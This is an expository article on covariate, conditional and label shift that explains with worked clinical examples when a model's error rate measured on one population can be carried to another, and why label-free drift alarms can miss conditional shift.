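# Covariate shift and conditional shift: when an error estimate can be trusted on a new population

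## Two ways a new population can differ, and what each does to the error rate

Covariate shift and conditional shift are two ways a population can differ from the one used to measure a model's errors. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, as when a clinic sees more old patients than the clinic that tested the model. Under conditional shift, cases that look the same on record turn out differently in the two populations. Both can happen together. The distinction matters most to people who have records of the new cases but don't yet know the right answers for them, because those records alone are enough to correct the old error rate for covariate shift but not for conditional shift.

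*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have a larger share of the kinds of people the model was already often wrong about in West Virginia. Or people with the same demographics might have different chances of employment in the two states. An analyst who had the model's errors in West Virginia and a Maryland census without employment data could have predicted only the part of the drop that came from the different mix of people.

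The source population, written P, is the one on which someone has measured the model's errors, with inputs and outcomes both known. The target population, Q, is the new one, whose error rate somebody needs. The input X is whatever the record holds about a case before its outcome is known; statisticians call such variables covariates. The outcome Y, or label, is the correct answer. A loss function ℓ scores the model's output f(X) against Y, and for a plain right-or-wrong judgement it equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The expected loss over a whole population is the model's risk there, which with this 0-or-1 loss is just the error rate. The expected loss among cases with one particular input x is the conditional risk:

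R_P(x) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

with R_Q(x) for the same quantity in the target. X may hold more than the model itself uses. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, give the model only a subset of the covariates and use the full set to carry its error over to the target.

### A running example

A model clears patients as healthy. Each population consists of cleared patients, an error is a cleared patient who is ill, and the only input is age group.

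| | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate in source | Error rate in target, group rates unchanged | Error rate in target, older group's rate risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Older | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 8% | 14% | 20% |

The bottom row is calculated from the rows above it. In the source, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. With the target's ages and the source's group rates, it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. If the older group's rate also rises to 30%, it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. The model is the same in all three cases and the ages are the same in the last two, so you can't tell from the target patients' ages whether the error rate is 14% or 20%.

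### What changes, and what people call it

Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), where P(X) is how common each input is and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. In covariate shift, the distribution of X differs between P and Q, but the distribution of Y given X is the same. In conditional shift, the distribution of Y given X differs, whether or not the distribution of X does too. In the example, covariate shift alone produces the 14%, and both shifts together produce the 20%.

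The same joint distribution can also be written as P(Y) P(X|Y). Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome differs while the distribution of X given Y stays the same. This usually brings a conditional shift with it, as the age groups show. Of 1,000 cleared patients in the source, 80 are ill, 40 of them younger and 40 older. Of the 920 healthy ones, 760 are younger and 160 older. Suppose illness doubles among cleared patients, while the ill and the healthy each keep their old age profile. There are now 160 ill patients, 80 in each age group, and 840 healthy ones, about 694 younger and 146 older. The error rate rises from 5% to about 10% in the younger group and from 20% to about 35% in the older group. The share of younger patients falls only from 80% to 77%, so an analyst who corrected for age alone would report an error rate of 8.4% when the true rate is 16%.

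Whether a change is a covariate or conditional shift depends on what X records. Suppose that in both populations the error rate is 40% for older smokers and 10% for older non-smokers. If a third of older patients smoke in the source population and two thirds do in the target, the error rate for older patients is 20% in the source and 30% in the target. This is a conditional shift if X records only age, but a covariate shift if X also records smoking. In the second case, the 30% can be calculated by reweighting the source error rates to match the target's share of smokers. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest that one remedy for a large conditional shift is to look for additional covariates that make the relation between inputs and outcomes similar again.

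These shifts go by several names. Covariate shift is also called "population drift" or "X shift", and medical statisticians speak of populations with a different "case-mix". Morrison and colleagues call the assumption that Y given X stays the same "conditional exchangeability". Conditional shift is also called concept shift, concept drift or Y|X shift, though Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, use "drift" only for changes over time. Label shift is also called prior shift or prior probability shift.

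The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), a paper about fitting a model rather than estimating its error. It deals with surveys and designed experiments in which the observed covariate has a different distribution than in the whole population, and it corrects for this by weighting each observation by the ratio of the two densities. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Shimodaira recalled inventing the phrase for a title and described covariate shift as a special form of what statisticians had long called selection bias. The same volume also popularized "dataset shift" as the name for any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

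By 2012 so many terms were in use that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize them in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in the distribution of Y given X, the reverse of ordinary usage. Their definitions are narrower than the ones above. They use covariate shift only where the inputs cause the outcome, as age may cause illness, and not where the outcome causes the inputs, as illness causes symptoms. Where the inputs cause the outcome, they also use concept shift only if the distribution of X has not changed. The 20% case, in which both factors change, therefore has no name of its own. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside as rarer than the others and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Cai and colleagues instead assume that real shifts combine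 both types, which is the safer assumption for anyone estimating an error rate.

The computer scientist Shai Ben-David raises a deeper objection to the definition in the closing chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. With two age groups, "the same outcomes for the same inputs" is a substantive claim, because every input appears many times in both populations. With images or long medical records, hardly any input appears twice. Every source case could then have the label 1 and every target case the label 0, and one fixed rule linking inputs to labels would still fit both sets. Ben-David concludes that the assumption is close to empty unless it comes with some restriction on how outcomes may vary from one input to the next, such as that similar inputs have similar outcomes or that a simple function approximates the labels well. Any practical use of the assumption on complex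 inputs relies on a restriction of this kind, whether or not the analyst states it.

### The bias of a reweighted estimate

Covariate shift doesn't change the right prediction for a person with given covariates, but it can change the error rate, which is an average over people. In the opening chapter of the same volume, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits after a public smoking ban. The ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk of a person with given habits. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a covariate a "prediction error modifier" if the model's expected error varies with it, as it does with age in the running example. When such a covariate has a different distribution in the target, the source error rate will generally be wrong there.

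A simulation shows the size of the effect. Outcomes became noisier as X grew, and large values of X were more common in the target than in the source. Even a model of the correct form had an average squared error of 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target, although the relation between X and Y was the same in both. Over 10,000 runs, the reweighted source errors also averaged 45.8.

The reason reweighting works takes three steps, which Steingrimsson and colleagues set out in their proof. The target risk is the average of the target's conditional risks over the target's inputs:

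E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_Q[R_Q(X)]

This holds for any population; it is the arithmetic of the table's bottom row. If the distribution of Y given X is the same in both populations, then R_Q(x) = R_P(x) for every x, and so

E_Q[R_Q(X)] = E_Q[R_P(X)]

This is the only place where the assumption comes in. The right-hand side needs source errors and target inputs and nothing else, though it does need every input found in the target to occur in the source as well, since otherwise R_P(x) has no value there. Finally, an average over target inputs equals a weighted average over source cases:

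E_Q[R_P(X)] = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies (or densities) of input x in the source and target populations, and w(x) is the importance weight. In the example, the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger patient and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. The reweighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%. Steingrimsson and colleagues stress that the method is as valid for a bad model as for a good one.

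Now drop the assumption and keep everything else ideal, with exact weights (in practice the analyst must estimate them) and unlimited source data. The reweighted estimate still converges on E_Q[R_P(X)], while the truth is E_Q[R_Q(X)]. Its bias, the estimate minus the truth, is therefore

bias = −E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]

The estimate is too low by the average rise in conditional risk, averaged over the target's inputs. In the example, the younger group's risk is unchanged and the older group's has risen by 10 points, so the bias is −(0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10) = −6 points, which is the gap between 14% and 20%. Neither more source data nor better weights will shrink this bias. It also depends on the target's mix. If 90% of the target patients were older, the same 10-point rise would produce a bias of −9 points.

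The mix over which one averages deserves care, because a very similar expression appears in the literature with a different one. Cai and colleagues split the whole change in risk between two populations into three terms, for use when some labels from the target are available. The middle term is the average of R_Q(X) − R_P(X), but over a "shared distribution" that gives most weight to inputs common in both populations. Their preferred formula makes the frequency of each input proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which in the running example gives 64% younger and 36% older. The full rise from 8% to 20% then splits as follows:

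- 2.4 points for moving from the source mix to the shared mix at the old group rates
- 3.6 points for the change in group rates, at the shared mix
- 6 points for moving from the shared mix to the target mix at the new group rates

This is a sensible choice for diagnosis, since a comparison of conditional risks is unreliable on inputs that one population hardly contains. But the bias of the reweighted estimate is 6 points, not 3.6, because the last term uses the new group rates and so includes part of the effect of their being higher.

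### What has to stay the same

The bias formula shows that an estimate can be correct without full covariate shift. It is correct whenever E_Q[R_Q(X)] = E_Q[R_P(X)], meaning that the average conditional risk over the target's inputs stays the same. Outcomes may change without affecting the loss. If Y named the patient's disease, heart disease could become more common and cancer rarer within each age group, and the error rate would stay the same as long as the total share of ill patients did. Changes in conditional risk may also cancel. If the younger group's error rate rises from 5% to 8% and the older group's falls from 20% to 18%, the target's error rate is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 18% = 14%, which equals the reweighted estimate even though the conditional risk has changed for every patient.

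Cancellation is unreliable because it holds only for a particular model, loss and mix of inputs. If 80% of the target patients were older, the same two changes would give a true error rate of 16%, but the reweighted estimate would be 17%. An analyst can sometimes argue from knowledge of the subject that outcomes depend on the inputs as they did before, but it is much harder to find a reason why two changes should offset each other. So it is usually better to state and defend the stronger assumption, even though the weaker one would be enough.

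Mean exchangeability requires only that the average outcome for each input be the same in both populations. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to requiring the same conditional distribution, because the average determines the whole distribution. For a numerical outcome it is a weaker condition, and Steingrimsson and colleagues show that it is not enough to carry over an error measure such as the mean squared error. For example, if a model predicts 10 for an input whose source outcomes are 9 or 11 with equal chance, the mean squared error for that input is 1. If the target outcomes are 7 or 13 with equal chance, the average is still 10 but the mean squared error is 9. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) similarly assumes that the whole conditional distribution is the same, because its method is meant to carry over general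 parameters and not only the mean outcome.

The bias can also have either sign. If a conditional shift makes the model's task easier, the reweighted estimate is too high. Suppose that, since the source data were collected, better treatment has cut illness among cleared older patients, and their error rate has dropped from 20% to 10%. The target's error rate is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%, but the reweighted estimate is still 14%. The source's error rate is also 8%, so someone who ignored both shifts would report the right number by luck.

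## What unlabelled data from the new population can and cannot settle

In the running example, the target patients' ages are equally consistent with error rates of 14% and 20%. Every method that estimates an error rate without target labels has to assume how outcomes depend on inputs in the target population.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove when a classifier's accuracy in the target can be identified. They assume the analyst knows the full joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the source and the full distribution of inputs in the target, so there is no sampling error. A quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions fix its value. Proposition 1 states that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identified if and only if the data and assumptions leave exactly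 one possible Q(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given inputs in the target.

One half of the proof is short. If only one Q(Y|X) is possible, the analyst can work out any classifier's error at each input and average over the target's inputs, which are known. For the other half, suppose that two candidates, Q₁ and Q₂, both fit the data and the assumptions, and that the outcome is 0 or 1. Now build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever Q₁ makes the outcome 1 more likely than Q₂ does, and predicts 1 wherever Q₁ makes it less likely. At every input where the candidates disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under Q₁, and over the whole target

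error under Q₁ − error under Q₂ = E_Q[ |Q₁(Y=1|X) − Q₂(Y=1|X)| ] > 0

Both candidates match all the data the analyst has, so the analyst cannot calculate from those data which of the two error rates is true. For a particular model, the two candidates may imply the same error rate, for example when changes in conditional risk cancel, but an analyst without labels cannot know that they do.

### One set of ages, two error rates

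Suppose 30% of the target patients are older, compared with 20% in the source. Under covariate shift, the error rates stay at 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, so the overall error rate in the target is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

Under label shift, the ill and the healthy keep their source age profiles, with 50% and 17.4% older patients respectively. If π is the share of ill patients in the target, its share of older patients must be

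π × 50% + (1 − π) × 17.4% = 30%

which gives π = 38.7%. The model has cleared all these patients, so 38.7% is also its error rate.

| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of target | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Error rate under covariate shift | 5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Error rate under label shift | 27.6% | 64.4% | 38.7% |

The two error rates differ by a factor of four, and the ages fit both exactly. This model is the classifier that the proof would construct, because it classifies everyone as healthy and label shift makes illness more likely in both groups. The difference is smaller for other models. One that classified every younger patient as healthy and every older patient as ill would have an error rate of 27.5% under covariate shift and 30% under label shift.

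Garg and colleagues show, as a corollary of Proposition 1, that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. Their example has a single numerical input. In the source, cases with outcome 0 follow a bell curve around one value, cases with outcome 1 follow a bell curve of equal width around another, and a share α of all cases has outcome 0. The target's inputs are a mix of the same two curves, with a share β from the first. These inputs are equally consistent with label shift, in which the frequency of outcome 0 moves from α to β, and with covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same as in the source.

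The two readings reweight the source errors differently. Under covariate shift, the weight is q(x)/p(x). Under label shift, it is β/α for a case with outcome 0 and (1 − β)/(1 − α) for a case with outcome 1. The two resulting error rates are equal if the outcomes are equally common in the source and the classifier switches its prediction exactly halfway between the two curves. Garg and colleagues state that the rates differ for every classifier, but one term in their calculation has the wrong sign. The corollary needs only some classifiers for which the rates differ, and there are many, including the model in the running example.

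An analyst who can't choose between the two assumptions may want to allow for both. "Factorizable joint shift" does this by weighting each case by the product of one factor that depends on X and another that depends on Y. Tasche (2026) explains in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, but that the target's inputs do not determine it without further constraints. In the running example, factorizable joint shift multiplies the odds of illness by the same number k in both age groups. The error rate is 9.5% with k = 1, 16.7% with k = 2 and 38.7% with k = 7.25, and other values of k can produce any error rate between 0 and 100%. All of these error rates are consistent with a target in which 30% of patients are older.

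More unlabelled data would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must include the right one at a fixed rate within every class. It constructs two target populations with the same inputs, but in one region of those inputs, a certain class occurs only in the second population. A rule that uses no target labels behaves identically in both. If it includes that class often enough to meet the required rate in the second population, it includes the class needlessly in the first, however many inputs are sampled. A method without target labels can therefore meet the required rate, but only by giving vaguer answers.

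### What the inputs can refute

Unlabelled data can still rule out some assumptions. Under label shift, the target's ages must be a mixture of two fixed profiles, one with 50% older patients and one with 17.4%, so the share of older patients must lie between those two figures. In the original example, 60% of the target patients are older, so label shift alone cannot explain the target's ages.

The check becomes stricter with more inputs. If the record held sex as well as age, there would be four groups, with three shares free to vary. Label shift would still allow only one number to vary, the share of ill patients, so most changes in the inputs would contradict label shift.

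Unlabelled data from the target population cannot refute covariate shift, the assumption that P(Y|X) is the same in the source and the target. Where the populations overlap, the analyst can combine any distribution of target inputs with the source's P(Y|X) to get a joint distribution consistent with all the observed data. If the target contains inputs that the source lacks, the data still don't refute the assumption, but the analyst can't use it to infer P(Y|X) for those inputs.

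*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares the problem with one in causal inference. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect without an experiment often assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. They can't test this because they never see how the people treated would have fared without treatment. Most of the paper's shift assumptions are untestable for the same reason, because the data needed to test them are missing. The paper recommends relying on background knowledge about which shifts are plausible.

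When label shift fits a target with many recorded inputs, the fit is some evidence for label shift, because it could have failed to fit. It doesn't rule out covariate shift, which would fit the same target. A good fit is no evidence for covariate shift, because covariate shift could not have failed to fit. The failure of label shift is no evidence for covariate shift either, because both assumptions may be wrong.

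### Why covariate shift is the usual choice

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call covariate shift perhaps the most widely adopted assumption about distribution shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume P(Y|X) is unchanged. Tasche attributes the popularity of both covariate shift and label shift to their intuitive appeal and manageable computation.

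Covariate shift is easier to handle than label shift because the missing Q(Y|X) is the same as the source's P(Y|X), and the analyst already has data on that. Under label shift, the analyst must first work out how common each outcome is in the target, which is possible only if the inputs are distributed differently for different outcomes. For example, if ill and healthy people had the same age profile, every illness rate would fit the target's ages, and the analyst could not work out the rate from them.

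Assuming covariate shift also requires no model of the outcome, since the weights come from inputs alone. When there is overlap, it always gives an estimate, even in cases such as the 60% target, where assuming label shift gives none. This is because unlabelled data cannot contradict the covariate shift assumption.

None of that makes the assumption more likely to be true. A better reason to make it is that in some tasks the rule linking inputs to labels is stable. For example, a program that marks each word's part of speech may be trained on news articles and then used on fiction. The sentences will be different, but whether a given word in a given sentence is a noun depends on grammar, which both genres share. By contrast, the 20% illness rate among older cleared patients reflects treatments, habits and referral practices that the record leaves out, and these can easily differ between clinics.

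### Learning a new model and estimating the error of an old one

The best-known negative results about covariate shift concern learning. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that receives labelled cases from the source and unlabelled ones from the target, and has to produce a classifier for the target. They compare its error with that of the best classifier in some fixed class, such as all rules that predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Three assumptions might help the learner:

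- Covariate shift holds.
- The inputs have similar distributions in the two populations, as judged by the regions on which two classifiers in the class can disagree.
- Some single classifier in the class has a low error in both populations.

Earlier work showed that similar inputs and a good shared classifier are together enough. The two theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If it is assumed in place of one of them, then for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives the learner at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half the cases.

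The proof for similar inputs uses points on a line. The source's inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with label 0. The target's inputs are the even multiples, so the two sets interleave finely and no threshold rule can separate them. The target's labels may be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no input occurs in both populations. The learner sees the same data in both cases. Any classifier it produces has error rates under the two labellings that add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

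For the other theorem, Ben-David and colleagues place the whole target in a short stretch of the line that contains only a small part of the source. Mislabelling that stretch adds little to a classifier's error on the source, so some classifier does well on both the source and the target whether the target's labels are all 0 or all 1. The learner can't tell which of these two labellings the target has.

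Both constructions lack overlap, because some points in the new population never occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving those points a very small probability in the source would restore overlap but leave the difficulty, since a source sample of ordinary size would almost never contain them.

Estimating the error of a fixed model requires less, because the analyst needs one average rather than a correct label for every input, much as a pollster can estimate a vote share without asking every voter. If the populations overlap, and the weights are known and never exceed some limit W, the reweighted average of n source errors has a standard error of at most √(W/n), however many distinct inputs there are. In the running example the larger weight is 3, so 10,000 source patients bring the standard error below 2 points. The theorems don't contradict this bound, but they show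 what happens when overlap fails or almost fails. In the construction with odd and even points, a model that always predicts 0 makes no errors in the source, and its error rate in the target is either 0 or 100%. Giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source would make W enormous and the bound useless.

Another pair of examples in the same paper shows how badly a conditional shift can mislead. In both, the source's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target's inputs all lie in a short stretch at the upper end, where every source case has label 1. The target's labels there are all 1 in the first example and all 0 in the second. Ben-David and colleagues use the pair to show that training on reweighted source data can produce a nearly perfect classifier in one case and a nearly always wrong one in the other. Reweighted error estimates can be just as wrong. A model that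 predicts 0 on that stretch gets an estimate of 100% in both examples, which is correct in the first, but the model makes no errors in the second.

### Sparse joint shift, a rival assumption

Chen and colleagues propose an assumption, called sparse joint shift, under which the error rate can still be identified when outcomes and inputs shift together. The outcome and a small set of features may change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the outcome and the shifted features, stays the same. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Over two years the departure rate rises in some states and falls in others, but within each state the customers who leave look as they did before, and so do those who stay.

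The running example needs one more input to show how this works. Suppose that a blood marker is raised in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, in both age groups and both populations. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), which studies a narrower version of sparse joint shift, uses a similar case: the intensity of a symptom, given age and disease, has about the same distribution in source and target. If a share r of some group is ill, the share with a raised marker is

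s = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), and so r = (s − 0.1)/0.8

In the source, 26% of older patients have a raised marker, which corresponds to the known 20% who are ill. If older target patients have a raised marker in 34% of cases, their illness rate is 30%. If the marker is still raised in 14% of younger patients, their illness rate is still 5%. With 60% older patients, the error rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. The analyst has thus recovered the effect of a conditional shift without any target labels.

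That result depends on the assumption, however. An analyst with the same data could instead assume covariate shift given both age and marker. In the source, 69.2% of older patients with a raised marker are ill, compared with 2.7% of those without one. Applying these rates to the target gives an illness rate of 25.3% among older patients and an overall error rate of 17.2%. The same inputs again support two answers. To choose between them, the analyst must decide which stays the same across the two populations, how the marker depends on illness or how illness depends on the marker.

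Sparse joint shift also has an identification condition. The marker was useful only because it differs between ill and healthy patients of the same age. In general, with the values of the shifted features held fixed, the distributions of the remaining features for the different outcomes must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If the analyst doesn't know which features shifted, this must hold after setting aside both the true set and any rival set of the permitted size. Sparsity matters because, if more than half of the features may shift, these two sets may leave no features to identify the outcome. With only age and the marker on record, the calculation above depends on knowing that age is the feature that shifted.

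Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, gives a more transparent version of this condition and finds inconsistencies in the original algorithms. For two outcomes, the condition requires the remaining features to carry some information about the outcome that the shifted features lack. The paper also shows that, under this condition, sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail if the remaining features have the same distribution as in the source at each value of the shifted features. The choice between the two assumptions then doesn't matter. In the example, 26% of older target patients would have a raised marker, as in the source, and both assumptions would give 14%. An analyst can check without labels whether these distributions match, and Tasche suggests preferring covariate shift when they do because it is easier to handle.

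Chen and colleagues tested the idea on COVID-19 data by simulating a new variant. In the source data, 40% of tests were positive in both age groups. In the target data, they raised this to 80% for older people and 50% for younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6. The test favoured their method because the simulated shift satisfied its assumption exactly.

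They also tested their method on real differences between US states and between years. The better of their two versions had a typical error of 2.9 points on employment data, 1.9 on income data and 1.7 on insurance data, compared with 5.2, 3.4 and 5.0 for the covariate shift method. The label shift method had errors of 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1, and slightly beat the weaker of their two versions on the insurance data. The assumption therefore seems useful on tabular data of this sort, though three datasets are limited evidence. Garg and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence, but they acknowledge that their method must also fail under some shifts.

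### Why drift alarms can stay silent

While they wait for labels, many organisations that run a model install an alarm that compares new inputs with old ones, rather than estimating the model's error rate. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains that researchers who study such alarms call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), an alarm that has no labels can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of the two.

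The alarm computes a statistic T from the inputs alone. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so does T, whatever has happened to the outcomes. Suppose that 20% of patients in the target are older, just as in the source, but the error rate among them has risen from 20% to 30%. The overall error rate rises from 8% to 10%, but an alarm on age that goes off by chance in 5% of checks will still go off in 5%.

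Watching the model's outputs or its stated uncertainty instead doesn't help, because the model computes both from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper about models that rank shares, proves that under a pure conditional shift no summary of such label-free scores beats chance at detecting the change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposes an alarm based on the distribution of a classifier's predictions and reports that it sometimes detects concept shift as a by-product. The alarm can do this only when the distribution of inputs has changed too.

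*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such alarms on 1.37 million loans from the company Lending Club. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. The monitors tracked the input features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and the distribution of its confidence. To imitate a pure conditional shift, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcome of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 on, and left the features alone. In every year, all four monitors gave exactly the same readings as without the flips. Yet if the flips are random, a model that was right about 80% of loans would be right about only 65% after the largest of them.

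That result was certain in advance because none of the monitors uses outcomes. Solozobov presents it as a check that no label information had leaked into the software. It adds no evidence about how often pure conditional shifts occur. In another comparison, Solozobov added noise to three features in one scenario, and in a second scenario added the same noise and also flipped up to 20% of the outcomes. The monitors responded to the noise, but their readings were the same in both scenarios. An operator therefore can't tell from an alarm how much of the damage comes from a conditional shift.

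The monitors also reacted strongly to data that nobody had tampered with. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that all four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012. The readings did not show whether the model had become worse. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors rely on the assumption that inputs and outcomes often change together. Where they do, it is reasonable to collect labels after an alarm. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate has held steady, and an alarm is little help in estimating how much the error rate has changed.

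## Judging whether outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way

Target inputs alone cannot disprove covariate shift, so an analyst has to judge the assumption from knowledge of how the source and target records were produced. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends first establishing which patients got into the dataset, what equipment produced the images, and who assigned the labels under which rules. An analyst can do most of this before computing anything. The answers determine which variables to reweight on, and sometimes they show that reweighting won't work.

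### Is a variable missing?

A missing variable can turn a covariate shift into a conditional one, as in the earlier smoking example. An unrecorded past treatment that makes illness harder for the model to detect could do the same. Suppose the error rate for older patients in both populations is 10% without the treatment and 40% with it. If a third of older patients in the source and two thirds in the target had the treatment, that would explain why the group's error rate rose from 20% to 30%.

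If both sets of records include the treatment, the analyst can reweight three groups instead of two.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Importance weight | Error rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Older, untreated | 13.3% | 20% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Older, treated | 6.7% | 40% | 6 | 40% |

The reweighted estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 20%, which is the true rate, whereas reweighting on age alone gave 14%. However, the new estimate depends heavily on a small group of source patients, and the largest weight rises from 3 to 6. By the √(W/n) bound, the analyst therefore needs twice as many source cases for the same guaranteed precision.

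For any unrecorded variable V, the conditional risk is an average over its values:

R(x) = Σ R(x, v) P(v | x), summed over v

If V is a yes-or-no variable and R(x, v) is the same in both populations, the change in R(x) is the difference in error rate between V's two values, multiplied by the change in the share of cases with input x where V is yes. Here that is 30 points × 1/3 = 10 points. V therefore changes R(x) only if it affects errors and its frequency among cases with input x differs between the populations. If a clinician is confident that the treated share differs by at most 10 points, this difference can change the older group's error rate by at most 3 points and the overall rate by at most 1.8. Education is an obvious candidate for V in the employment model that lost accuracy between West Virginia and Maryland.

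Adding variables can also make an estimate worse. Suppose that 20% of cleared older patients are ill in both populations, so reweighting on age alone would give the right rate for them. The record also shows whether a doctor has referred the patient to a specialist. In the source, doctors have referred 50% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so 55.6% of patients with a referral are ill, compared with 12.2% of those without one. In the target, doctors have referred 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, or 48% of the group overall. An analyst who reweights on referral would therefore estimate that 0.48 × 55.6% + 0.52 × 12.2% = 33% of these patients are ill, when the true rate is 20%.

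Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, simulate shifts of this kind, in which a variable's link to the disease changes while the disease stays equally common. They find that a model that uses the variable may do worse in the target population than one that leaves it out. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that a stand-in for a hidden cause always reduces the conditional shift if it carries extra information about the outcome. But their result assumes that the populations differ only in how common the hidden cause is, so it doesn't cover the referral example, where the doctors' habits differ too. A variable is therefore worth adding if there is reason to think that it relates to the outcome in the same way in both populations. This is more likely for a treatment's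 biological effect than for a note whose meaning depends on local custom.

### Has information been thrown away?

Sometimes the missing variable was in the record, but the analyst removed it. The analyst may reweight on age and sex because a census supplies nothing else for the target, group ages into bands, or replace an image with a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that the covariate shift assumption can hold for the full inputs but fail for the reduced ones. In the table above, for example, the assumption holds for age and treatment together but not for age alone.

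It is safe to reduce the inputs if the reduced version is sufficient. Write T(X) for what remains of X. Then T is sufficient if, in the source,

P(Y=1 | T(X)) = P(Y=1 | X)

A reduction T of the inputs is sufficient if all the cases it merges have the same outcome probability. Tasche's main theorem concerns all targets that overlap with the source and are related to it by covariate shift on the full inputs. Covariate shift also holds on the reduced inputs for all of these targets if and only if T is sufficient.

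The "only if" half holds because a T that is not sufficient merges cases with different outcome probabilities, and some target will contain only one kind of those cases. In a target made up entirely of treated older patients, for example, covariate shift holds for age and treatment and the error rate is 40%, but the estimate from age alone is 20%. The general proof likewise constructs a target by restricting the source to an arbitrary set of inputs. An insufficient reduction can still work for a particular target. Age would have been enough here if a third of the older target patients had been treated, as in the source.

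Even a seemingly mild simplification of the input can make an estimate much less accurate. In Tasche's example, the outcome is positive in 30% of source cases. The single numerical input follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 1.5 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. The target's inputs follow a slightly wider bell curve centred at 2.5. Under covariate shift, about 76% of target cases are positive. Suppose the analyst records only whether the input is above or below a cut-off, then reweights the two groups. A cut-off at 0.75, midway between the centres of the two source curves, gives an estimate of about 56%, and no cut-off gives more than about 65%. These estimates are too low because target cases above the cut-off tend to lie further above it than source cases do, and the simplified input doesn't record how far.

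The theorem applies to any yes-or-no event, so Y can be replaced with "the model is wrong". For an error estimate, the discarded inputs must not help predict the model's errors once the remaining inputs are known. Sufficiency depends only on the source population, where outcomes are known, so an analyst can check it without target labels. Among older source patients, the error rate is 10% without the treatment and 40% with it, so age alone fails the check. Passing would support discarding the other inputs, but it wouldn't show that covariate shift held for the full set of inputs.

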